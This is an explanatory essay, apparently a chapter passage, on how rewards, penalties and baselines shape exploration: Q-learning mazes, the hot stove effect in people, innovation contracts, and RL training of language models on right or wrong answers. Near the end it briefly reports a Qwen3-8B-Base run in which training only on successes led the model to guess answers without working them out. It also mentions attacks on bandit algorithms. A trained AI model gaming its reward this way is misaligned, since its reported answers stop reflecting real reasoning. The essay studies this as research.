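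Under goal-reward, the learner receives nothing until it reaches the exit. Until then, all its estimates stay at zero, however often it has gone back to the start, so it can only guess. If it chooses at random, it takes 10 moves on average to reach the exit when the exit is the fourth room, 3,070 when it is the twelfth, and over 3.1 million when it is the twenty-second.

The next table shows the learner moving through four rooms under action-penalty. Whenever the two doors have equal estimates, it has the bad luck to choose the back door.

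| Move | Room | Door used | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Forward | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Second | Back | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | First | Forward | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Second | Forward | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Third | Back | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | First | Forward | −1 | −2 |
| 7 | Second | Forward | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | Third | Forward | 0 | −1 |

Each back door misleads the learner only once. After that its estimate is −2, and the forward door looks better.

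We can also work out the longest the search could take. If we drop the minus signs, we can think of each estimate as a predicted number of moves to the exit.

1. No prediction is ever too high. They all start at zero, and each update adds one move to a prediction that wasn't too high itself.
2. Suppose the best prediction is a in the room the learner leaves and b in the room it enters. The prediction for the door it used changes from a to 1 + b, so the total of all the predictions rises by 1 + b − a.
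3. The b of one move is the a of the next, so these terms cancel over the whole search. The total therefore rises by exactly 1 per move on average, and the number of moves equals the total of the final predictions. In the table, this is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8.
4. By the first step, that total can't exceed the sum of the true distances to the exit through every door.

For 12 rooms the sum is 186, and for 22 rooms it is 671. The learner can't take longer than that, whatever its luck.

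When each of n states can have many actions, the worst-case limit on moves grows as n³. Koenig and Simmons prove in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no algorithm that starts without knowing the layout has a worst case that grows more slowly. With 100 states, for example, there is a layout in which any such algorithm may need 166,650 moves. But action penalties don't make the search efficient in every layout. In one with 101 states, Q-learning may need at least 62,475 moves, while a version that remembers a map and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

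Changing the starting estimates works for the same reason. With goal-reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and starting estimates of 1, using a door for the first time lowers its estimate from 1 to 0.9, so it looks worse than a door the learner hasn't tried. A principal who can't set the learner's starting estimates can usually still penalize each step.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares goal-reward and action-penalty with a third design that combines them, penalizing each step and rewarding arrival at the goal. It looks at the *action gap*, which is how much better the best action is than the next best. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gap is about 0.0024 under goal-reward, 0.0485 under action-penalty and 0.0509 under the combined design. The gap under action-penalty is about 20 times the gap under goal-reward because penalizing every step multiplies differences in value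 by 1/(1 − 0.95). A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap as action-penalty, but it wouldn't shorten the first search, since the learner would still get no feedback until it reached the goal.

These proofs assume that each action always has the same result. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online history of this research, lists later results for tasks that involve chance. In 1998, Kearns and Singh showed that a broad class of such tasks can also be explored in polynomial time. Brafman and Tennenholtz later obtained the same result with another form of optimism, adding an allowance for uncertainty to the rewards the learner observes.

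Penalizing every move can be dangerous when a task contains traps. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that may fall down a staircase, where arriving matters more than arriving quickly. Suppose a safe route takes 12 moves, and a short one takes 2 but has a 10% chance of a fall that ends the run. If the only penalty is 1 per move, the robot takes the short route, because its total penalty is 2 instead of 12. The principal would have to add a penalty of more than 100 for falling, or a reward of more than 100 for arriving, to make the robot prefer the safe route.

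### Shifting every reward in deep reinforcement learning

Koenig and Simmons's learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces all the estimates, so changing one tends to change others. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding a constant to every reward still works there like changing the starting estimates. The experiments are a few years old and small by today's standards, with ten runs per result, but they cover both positive and negative constants.

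| Setting | Constant added to every reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five exploration tasks with rare rewards | −0.5 | Better than no shift |
| Five simulated robots learning to move | −0.5, 0 and +0.5, in three separate networks | Better than the standard algorithm in all five |
| Simulated robots learning from a fixed record of 10,000 moves | +8 in most cases | Better than no shift, while a negative shift made learning worse |

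A positive shift suits the case in the last row because the learner can't try anything for itself. Optimism about untried actions helps a learner that can experiment, but it would mislead this one, which has no way to find out if it is wrong to believe that an action missing from the record is excellent. A positive shift makes such actions look poor compared with those in the record, so the learner avoids them.

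In the exploration tasks, Sun and colleagues also found that adding a popular curiosity reward, Random Network Distillation, to a standard value-based learner made it explore less well than no bonus. The method gives the learner a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. At the start everything is new, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere. But the learner receives it only after taking an action, so the actions it has tried look better than the ones it hasn't. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, the same method helped.

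Sun and colleagues have no theory of how large the shift should be, and the best size varied widely. On one task with recorded data, +50 worked better than +8. On another, they used +1 because larger shifts did harm. The equivalence also relies on the network giving estimates near zero for actions unlike any it has tried. If the network learns that everything so far is worth about −10 and applies that estimate to untried actions, the optimism disappears. Adding a constant can also change which policy is best if the learner can affect when the task ends, as in the maze that ends when the learner gets out.

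The later experiments by Müller and Kudenko, in which a constant added to a shaping potential improved learning, point the same way.

### The hot stove effect

Disappointment can help a learner by making it try something else, but when rewards are noisy, it can also make the learner give up on a good action. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A learner that repeats what has gone well stops sampling actions that looked bad at first, so it never corrects the error if they are better than they looked.

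Suppose a student has a familiar method that always gives a reward of 0 and a new one that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The new method's average reward is 0.2. He tries it first, continues until the average reward he has observed from it falls below zero, and then returns to the familiar method for good.

He gives up after the first try 40% of the time, and within five tries 54% of the time. To find the chance that he ever gives up, let x be the probability that his running total ever falls to 1 below its current level. Either it falls at once, or it rises by 1 and then has to fall by 1 twice, so

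x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The relevant solution is x = 2/3, so two out of three students end up rejecting the better method and never discover their mistake. But if the new method were worth −0.2, with the two probabilities exchanged, every student who mistakenly took it up would eventually abandon it, after five tries on average.

A learner can underestimate an action without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner tries an action twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The action's true value is 0, and its rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has a mean of −0.141 and is below zero 58.7% of the time.

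The bias arises because later samples dilute high early averages more than low ones. If the first two tries average +1, ten more samples averaging zero reduce the average to about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more sample near zero only brings the average to about −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards.

Denrell also considers a perfectly rational learner that uses Bayes' rule and allows for the size of each sample. The average belief across many such learners is correct, but under standard assumptions most of them still end up with a belief below that average, offset by a minority with high beliefs. More careful reasoning therefore doesn't fully remove the effect, because it can't supply the missing information.

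#### A charge on everything and a penalty on one action

A penalty on every action keeps the learner exploring, because the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't. If only one action carries a penalty, the learner avoids that action because it looks worse than all the others.

Penalizing every action doesn't prevent the hot stove effect either. If the student receives a penalty of 1 whichever method he uses, the new method's average still falls below the familiar one's at the same moment as it would without the penalty. The penalty gets him to try each method once, but it doesn't get him to return to one he has rejected.

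A bonus on the new method can do more. If the teacher adds 1 every time the student uses it, his reward is never below zero and he never gives the method up. She can also add 1 to only the first five results. His own results would then have to total −6, instead of −1, before he gave up. This reduces the chance that he gives up from 67% to (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A student who began with an estimate of 1 and gave it as much weight as five tries would do equally well without a bonus.

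Because he is patient, he also stays longer with a bad method. If the new method were really worth −0.2, he would take 30 tries on average to abandon it, instead of 5. Denrell and March find that learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are more willing to take up risky and new activities, but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

Penalties are especially risky when the principal makes mistakes. Suppose checking his answers is worth 0.8 to the student, including a bonus, and handing the work in unchecked is worth 0.5. In one checked assignment out of ten, the teacher wrongly suspects him of copying and takes away 1. Checking is still worth 0.7 on average, so he should keep doing it. But a single false penalty in the first three assignments brings his average below 0.5, and he stops. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. False alarms like those of the model that criticised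 its own attempts in Li and Shi's experiments could therefore do more harm than you would expect from their number.

The same effect helps the principal when an action really is harmful. A few early penalties can keep the learner away from it long after the principal has stopped watching, just as a few large reward reductions at the start were mostly responsible for the success of Jun and colleagues' attacks on bandit algorithms. But the learner also won't notice if the action later becomes harmless.

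#### How strong the effect is in people

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems. The students saw only the payoff from the button they clicked. The table compares their choices with those in earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, which used the same problems with 48 people per problem.

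| Better button | Other button | Chose the better button (Fujikawa) | Chose the better button (Barron and Erev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, 80% of the time | 3 points every time | 48% | 63% |
| 4 points, 20% of the time | 3 points, 25% of the time | 55% | 51% |
| 32 points, 10% of the time | 3 points every time | 22% | 28% |

In the first problem, three students clicked the better button exactly once in 400 rounds, and two never clicked it. The three who clicked it once closely resemble Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. But five students chose the better button more than 90% of the time, so the overall figure of 48% combines students who behaved very differently.

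The third problem is weaker evidence for the hot stove effect than it seems. People also tend to rely on small samples, and a small sample of the better button usually contains no 32s, so this tendency would also lead them to avoid that button. In the first problem the two tendencies conflict, because a small sample usually contains mostly 4s. Fujikawa concludes that they roughly cancelled out there, and that the hot stove effect is stronger than Barron and Erev had suggested. The difference between 48% and 63% could also come from the different groups of students.

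Showing people what the other button would have paid lets them correct a bad first impression without incentives and without clicking that button again. But this works only if they attend to the information. Rich and Gureckis, in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe a similar trap for learners who look at only some features of their options. A learner who wrongly decides that a feature is irrelevant stops looking at it, and so never learns that it matters.

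### When a rewarded routine replaces exploration

Success can also stop a learner from exploring. The learner at the start of this discussion stayed with an action worth 0.4 because it was better than nothing. People who earn a reward with one routine may similarly have little reason to look for another.

Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, reported that subjects who had earned rewards for successful sequences of responses were worse at discovering the rule in a later problem, whether or not the original rewards were still offered. When Schwartz rewarded people for varying their sequences, they developed new routines that met the requirement with as little variation as possible.

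A simple version of the task shows why repetition is a poor way to find a rule. Suppose a person has to press each of two keys four times to earn a reward, which can be done in 70 different orders. If the experimenter adds a hidden rule that the first press must be on the left key, 35 of those orders still work. Someone who always presses left four times and then right four times will earn the reward every time, but that success is equally consistent with a rule that the last press must be on the right, or that no other order works. To find out which rule is correct, the person has to try a different sequence and risk losing the reward.

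Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, describes four more experiments in which rewards for particular patterns harmed performance on later tasks, including tasks quite different from the original one. Schwartz worries that widespread use of rewards in teaching could make intelligent variation disappear from people's behaviour, but this worry goes far beyond what such experiments can support.

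The finding also failed a test that separated the effect of reward from that of practice. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990) compared three groups using a two-key task. One group earned rewards for a particular sequence, another received rewards regardless of what they did, and the third had no training. The first two groups became equally repetitive, so repeated exposure to the task may be enough to produce routines. All three groups then solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials.

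It therefore isn't clear that rewarding one sequence makes people worse at finding rules. But whatever these experiments show, a learner gains no information about the alternatives while it repeats a rewarded routine. This is also why a fall in policy entropy is a concern in training language models.

### Paying people to explore

A principal who wants the learner to discover something can't put a bonus on the target action, because she doesn't yet know which action that is. She can only reward results, and the timing of the reward matters a great deal. In his 2011 theory of incentives for innovation, Gustavo Manso concludes that a contract should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. He explains in Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance* that innovation requires people to try things without knowing whether they will work.

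In a two-period example, an employee can use a conventional method, which succeeds half the time, or try a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good or useless. If it is good, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is useless, it always fails, so the first try has a 40% chance of success. If the first try succeeds, the employee knows the method is good and uses it again, but if it fails, he goes back to the conventional method. The table shows his expected earnings under several contracts.

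| Contract | Uses the conventional method | Tries the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 for each success, and dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same, with severance pay of 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 for a success in the second period only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With ordinary pay for performance, trying the new method is barely worthwhile. The threat of dismissal makes trying it a mistake, because the new method is more likely to fail early. A fine of 0.5 for an early failure would have the same effect, because dismissal costs the employee that much in second-period pay. Severance pay reverses this effect. Paying only for later success encourages exploration most, because the first period then matters only for what the employee learns.

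A fixed wage also tolerates failure, but it gives the employee no reason to work in either period. If severance pay is too generous, an employee could fail on purpose to collect it, but the 0.4 in the example is much less than he can earn by working.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could fine-tune a previous manager's product, or look for a much better strategy by moving to a different location and changing the recipe completely. The study had 379 participants, according to SmartCompany.

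InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes a study by Ederer and Manso in which one group received a fixed wage and a second received half of the profits from all 20 periods. Members of a third group, whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success, explored more and were more likely to discover the best strategy. Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of termination undermined the incentive to innovate, and that "golden parachutes", which pay people who lose their position, reduced the damage.

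The experiment supports Manso's theory on both early failure and termination. It doesn't show that rewards in general discourage exploration, since the most successful contract was a form of payment by results. The lemonade stand also made experimenting unusually safe, because participants knew that they had 20 periods and could return to the previous manager's product at any time. Researchers have registered a direct replication with the same three contracts. Another registered study keeps ordinary pay for performance and tries to shift participants' attention towards exploring, which would be a cheaper remedy for firms that can't easily change their contracts.

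How often exploration is rewarded may matter as well as how much. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* (Teodorescu and Erev), people's willingness to try new options tended to follow the most frequent outcome of trying them. If so, they would explore too little when trying something new usually loses 1 but gains 20 one time in ten, even though this gains 1.1 on average. They would explore too much when it usually gains 1 but loses 20 one time in ten. A principal who wants people to explore might therefore do better with small rewards for most attempts than with a rare large one.

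However, large prizes can work when people compete. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company. A single prize produced significantly more novel work than the same sum shared among the ten best entries, and the choice of prize affected teams much more than individuals.

A single prize removes the reward for playing safe, so it can be compatible with tolerance for failure even though everyone but the winner gets nothing. Suppose the total prize is 10, a safe entry is certain to finish in the top ten but never first, and a novel entry finishes first 20% of the time and outside the top ten otherwise. If the top ten share the prize equally, the safe entry earns 1 and the novel one earns 0.2 on average. If the winner takes everything, the safe entry earns nothing and the novel one earns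 2 on average.

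## Training language models on successes, failures or both

A program can often check a language model's answers to mathematics or programming problems. A developer can then reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, or do both. Rewarding only right answers is a target-only bonus, and penalising only wrong ones is the matching set of penalties. A single update is the same on average under these two designs, but the trained models can differ greatly.

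### Learning from answers that a program can check

In each round of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to each problem and a checker marks them right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make right answers more likely.

A model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The *policy gradient* is the direction of change that raises the average reward. To estimate it, the algorithm takes the change that would make a sampled answer more likely and multiplies it by that answer's reward. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing.

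The usual measure of the result is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, by 50% to 40%. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves

1 − 0.6⁸ = 98%.

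A high pass@k is useful when a checker can pick out the right answer from many. It also matters for further training, because a model can be rewarded only for answers it sometimes gives.

### What one reward or penalty does

To see how an update works, we can treat a whole answer as one action. Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logarithm of answer a's probability is

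log πₐ = zₐ − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)),

where the z's are the logits. Raising zₐ by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount. Raising any logit zⱼ also raises the second term, by πⱼ times as much. So if the model gives answer a and receives a reward r, the update changes the logit of a by r(1 − πₐ) and the logit of every other answer j by −rπⱼ, both multiplied by a step size.

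| Event | Answer 1 (0.6) | Answer 2 (0.3) | Answer 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for answer 1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 1 for answer 2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Penalty of 1 for answer 3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Rewarding answer 1 lowers the probability of the other two, even if answer 3 is also right and the model hasn't sampled it yet. Penalising answer 2 raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

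A penalty therefore mostly raises the probability of whichever answer the model already prefers. With a step size of 0.1, penalising answer 2 changes the three probabilities to about 0.626, 0.275 and 0.099. Answer 3 becomes slightly less likely because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that penalizing wrong answers has two advantages. Penalties barely affect the ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, since a penalty on a token with probability 0.99 lowers its logit by only 0.01. They also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, so training makes no further updates on problems it has solved.

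### Why the average update is the same

Suppose only answer 1 is right. If the developer rewards right answers with 1 and gives wrong ones 0, the model earns a reward 60% of the time, and the average update is

0.6 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (0.24, −0.18, −0.06).

If she gives right answers 0 and wrong ones −1, it is

0.3 × (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) = (0.24, −0.18, −0.06).

The two reward schemes differ by 1 on every answer. Giving every answer the same reward has no effect on average, because the pushes in different directions cancel. In the student example, the same constant shift made a bonus on checking equivalent to penalties on everything else.

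In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) derive the same equality for any set of right and wrong answers. They describe many training methods in terms of a *baseline*, an amount that the algorithm subtracts from every reward. With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from successes, with a baseline of 1 it learns only from failures, and with anything in between it learns from both. For any fixed baseline, the average update raises the model's average success rate.

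The effects of single rewards and penalties can't fully explain why the designs lead to different models. A reward for answer 1 lowers answer 3's logit, while a penalty on answer 2 raises it. But the model sometimes gives answer 3 too, and the large penalty for doing so exactly makes up the difference.

### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They compared training only on successes and training only on failures against PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that use both. They tested the trained models on separate MATH problems and on problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table also includes their own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a reward of 0.1 for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one.

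| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
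| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Failures-only training raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as the standard algorithms did, although it never rewarded a right answer. It also kept pass@256 at or above its original level. Successes-only training lowered pass@256 on every test, and on MATH it did worse than the original model with as few as four attempts per problem.

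The competition results are less impressive than they look because the tests are short. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem. AMC23 has 40, so 97.5% is one problem short of a perfect score. The drop from 96.9% to 91.2% on MATH is better evidence that a model trained only on successes loses some of its abilities.

With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on both successes and failures worked about as well as training on failures alone. Zhu and colleagues turned off the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, to see whether training could recover the lost ability. Failures-only training reached 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64. GRPO, which trains on both, reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Successes-only training did not improve on the untrained model.

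Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with GRPO's own weights. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus a baseline, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. GRPO's baseline is the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, and GRPO divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

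Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and another used only those with advantages of zero or less. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests and over two other tests, one of programming and one of following instructions.

| Training | Maths, average accuracy | Maths, pass@64 | Other tests, average accuracy | Other tests, pass@64 | Entropy |
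|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 | – |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 | 0.118 |
| Advantages of zero or more | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 | 0.015 |
| Advantages of zero or less | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 | 0.884 |

*Entropy collapse* is a fall in policy entropy to a very low level. Training only on non-negative advantages caused the most severe collapse, while training only on non-positive advantages kept entropy high. Both methods had lower average accuracy than GRPO.

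High entropy didn't always mean useful variety. With non-positive advantages, pass@64 rose by 5 points on mathematics but fell from 80.5% to 62.1% on instruction-following. Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task.

### Where the difference comes from

The average update is the same only if the model learns from fresh samples and the algorithm applies the average exactly, and real training meets neither condition.

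#### Random samples

Suppose a model gives each of two right answers half the time. Successes-only training rewards whichever answer the model gives. With a step size of 1, one reward changes the split to 73:27. The favoured answer then appears more often and earns more rewards, but each reward for the rarer answer changes the model more. These effects cancel on average, though in any one run the model tends to drift towards one of the answers. Failures-only training never changes the split, because neither answer is wrong. Subtracting the average reward from each reward also keeps the split unchanged.

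If the model always gets a problem wrong, training only on successes does nothing, while training only on failures pushes the model at random from one mistake to another.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed how the baseline affects this drift in a small bandit problem with three actions, which gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With a low baseline, the learner quickly settled on one action, sometimes the second best. With a high one, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Chung and colleagues chose the two baselines so that the updates were equally noisy, so the amount of noise can't explain the difference. A low baseline makes most outcomes count as successes, so the learner repeats what it has just done, while a high baseline makes it less likely to do so, much as optimistic starting values do.

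They used a form of policy gradient that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, which exaggerates the effect of rare actions, but found similar behaviour with the ordinary form. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also suggests that preventing this early commitment may matter more than reducing noise, the traditional reason for using baselines.

A high baseline doesn't fully remove the risk that entropy will fall. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that receives a reward of 1 for every answer. The average update is zero, but the random updates still lower entropy on average, under a condition on how entropy varies. The same result holds if every answer receives −1. Penalizing a common answer usually raises entropy, but penalizing a rare one can lower it sharply.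 The paper's experiments showed these occasional sharp falls.

#### Tokens the model never tries

Random sampling has another effect on very unlikely tokens. In the three-answer example, a penalty on answer 2 raises the logit of answer 3 by 0.1, and a penalty on answer 3 lowers it by 0.9. If answer 3 had a probability of one in a million, a real training run might never sample it. Its logit would then only rise under failures-only training and only fall under successes-only training.

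These changes should be negligible, since they are proportional to the token's tiny probability. But developers usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Decugis and colleagues show that Adam can therefore turn tiny but consistent gradients into full-sized steps. These gradients cancel out when the advantages add up to zero, but when penalties dominate, all the untried tokens become more likely, however implausible they are.

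Decugis and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model's internal representations of right answers were more alike than those of wrong ones. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model repeatedly in a few directions, while penalising wrong ones pushes it in more varied directions. They think this is one reason why training only on successes leads a model to memorise.

#### Reusing samples and clipping

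Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch no longer reflects the model's current probabilities. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also *clip*, ignoring a token once its probability has moved more than a set amount, usually 20%, in the direction of the update.

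Suppose an update changes the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.21 and 0.09. With exact ratios and no clipping, rewarding only successes or penalising only failures would still produce the same average update, (0.21, −0.147, −0.063). But the probability of answer 2 has already fallen by 30%, so clipping removes its penalty. Clipping doesn't change the successes-only update, but the failures-only update becomes (0.063, 0.019, −0.082), which raises the logit of answer 2 even though that answer is wrong.

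*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much clipped, reused samples distort training. The combined update was about as large as one from fresh samples, but its direction differed by about 47 degrees. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a broad class of updates from old samples can leave the best policy unchanged only if they either use exact ratios for whole answers or combine a penalty for straying from a reference model with one particular baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore affect the update even on average.

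Jin and colleagues' results suggest that reusing batches also reduces variety. With one update per batch, GRPO reached a pass@64 of 74.4% on mathematics, slightly above the 73.5% from training only on non-positive advantages, even though GRPO used both positive and negative ones. With four updates per batch, its pass@64 fell to 71.3%. Using each batch once may therefore provide some of the variety that people credit to penalties.

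Clipping also had a large effect on entropy. When Jin and colleagues let probabilities rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping, entropy was 0.539 instead of 0.018. The higher limit mainly helps unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability from each batch.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments included both causes, since they used four updates per batch and clipped at 20%. None of these studies measured how much each cause contributed to the results.

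### Keeping only the right answers

*Rejection sampling* is the simplest way to train on successes. The model generates many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate the rest. Repeating this with answers from the latest version of the model amounts to giving right answers a reward of 1 and ignoring wrong ones.

Repeating rejection sampling matters because each round changes the model that generates the next round's examples. A right answer that happens not to appear in one round becomes less likely to appear in the next. Huang and colleagues contrast this with imitating a fixed set of answers, where random errors in one round don't change the model's target in the next.

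Training only on successes can keep a model's answers varied. One method that trains directly for pass@k generates k answers and rewards a right one only if all the others are wrong, because otherwise the group would have succeeded without it. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the other k − 1 answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), so the reward almost disappears once the model can solve the problem reliably. The method is wasteful because most groups contain either no right answer or more than one.

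Unlike a change of sign, methods like this change the average update. They make the amount the model learns from each problem depend on how often it already solves that problem. The table shows this dependence for several objectives that Decugis and colleagues analyse, relative to training for average success.

| Objective | Problem solved 10% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 90% of the time |
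|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| pass@8 | 3.8 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |
| MaxRL | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Balanced advantages, with penalties doubled | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

MaxRL trains the model to increase the logarithm of its success rate. This gives hard problems more weight than easy ones, but the weight on easy problems falls more slowly than it does with pass@8. The last row shows that unequal weights can unintentionally make the model learn more from problems it can already solve. This happens when the advantages would otherwise balance within each problem and the negative ones are doubled.

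Decugis and colleagues found that concentrating on problems with success rates between 25% and 40% gave the best pass@100. Their method, FADE, adjusts both the choice of problems and the balance between rewards and penalties during training. On a programming benchmark, it had a higher pass@k than the best fixed weighting at every k they tested.

### Using both signs unequally

Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates when they trained with penalties alone. They avoided this decline with Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps a small reward for right answers. On fresh samples, its average update has the same direction as the other two designs' updates, so the small reward must help in some other way, perhaps by offsetting the upward push on untried tokens.

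In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested several weightings of successes and failures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best gave successes half as much weight as failures. Doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures, so the ratio mattered more than the size of either weight. In a separate comparison on three models, Weighted-REINFORCE scored about one point higher on average across five benchmarks than DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

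Choosing which tokens to emphasise brought larger gains. The method gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right answers and to likely tokens in wrong ones. Both keep entropy from falling early in training. The method scored 3 to 5 points higher than DAPO, but it must phase out the extra weight because training could collapse if the imbalance lasted too long.

Jin and colleagues instead adjusted the weight on positive advantages during training, raising it when entropy was above a target and lowering it when entropy was below. This increased average accuracy on mathematics from 45.0% with ordinary GRPO to 45.7%, and pass@64 from 71.3% to 73.2%.

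Larger models seem to need less emphasis on failures. Decugis and colleagues weighted failures two to three times as heavily as successes for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.25 times as heavily for a 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest that small models' correct answers follow a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them is riskier. They advise starting with balanced weights and favouring failures only if entropy collapses.

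### Why penalties alone can fail

Tang and colleagues also trained three models on only successes or only failures, and got worse results than Zhu and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either alone, but less than with both together. For a model that had already learned from another model's reasoning, training on either alone made it worse. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training only on successes led the model to guess answers without working them out, while training only on failures brought no steady progress and ended with the model producing garbled text.

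The garbled text is to be expected from the analysis of untried tokens, since penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens without specifying which tokens should gain it. Tang and colleagues also appear to have made 16 updates per batch, compared with four in the earlier study, which may have made training less stable.

Even identical settings can lead to different outcomes. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs that put most of the weight on failures. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps. *NGRPO* (2025) also reports that fixed penalties can easily cause a collapse, and warns about groups in which every answer is wrong, where penalties push the model at random.

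Penalties are even more dangerous when the wrong answers come from a fixed collection. *RIFT* (2026) points out that if a model is simply trained to lower the logarithm of an answer's probability, the logarithm can fall forever. The push on the answer's logit doesn't fade as the answer becomes rare. A model that learns from its own fresh answers mostly avoids this problem, because it soon stops giving the penalised answer and so stops receiving the penalty.

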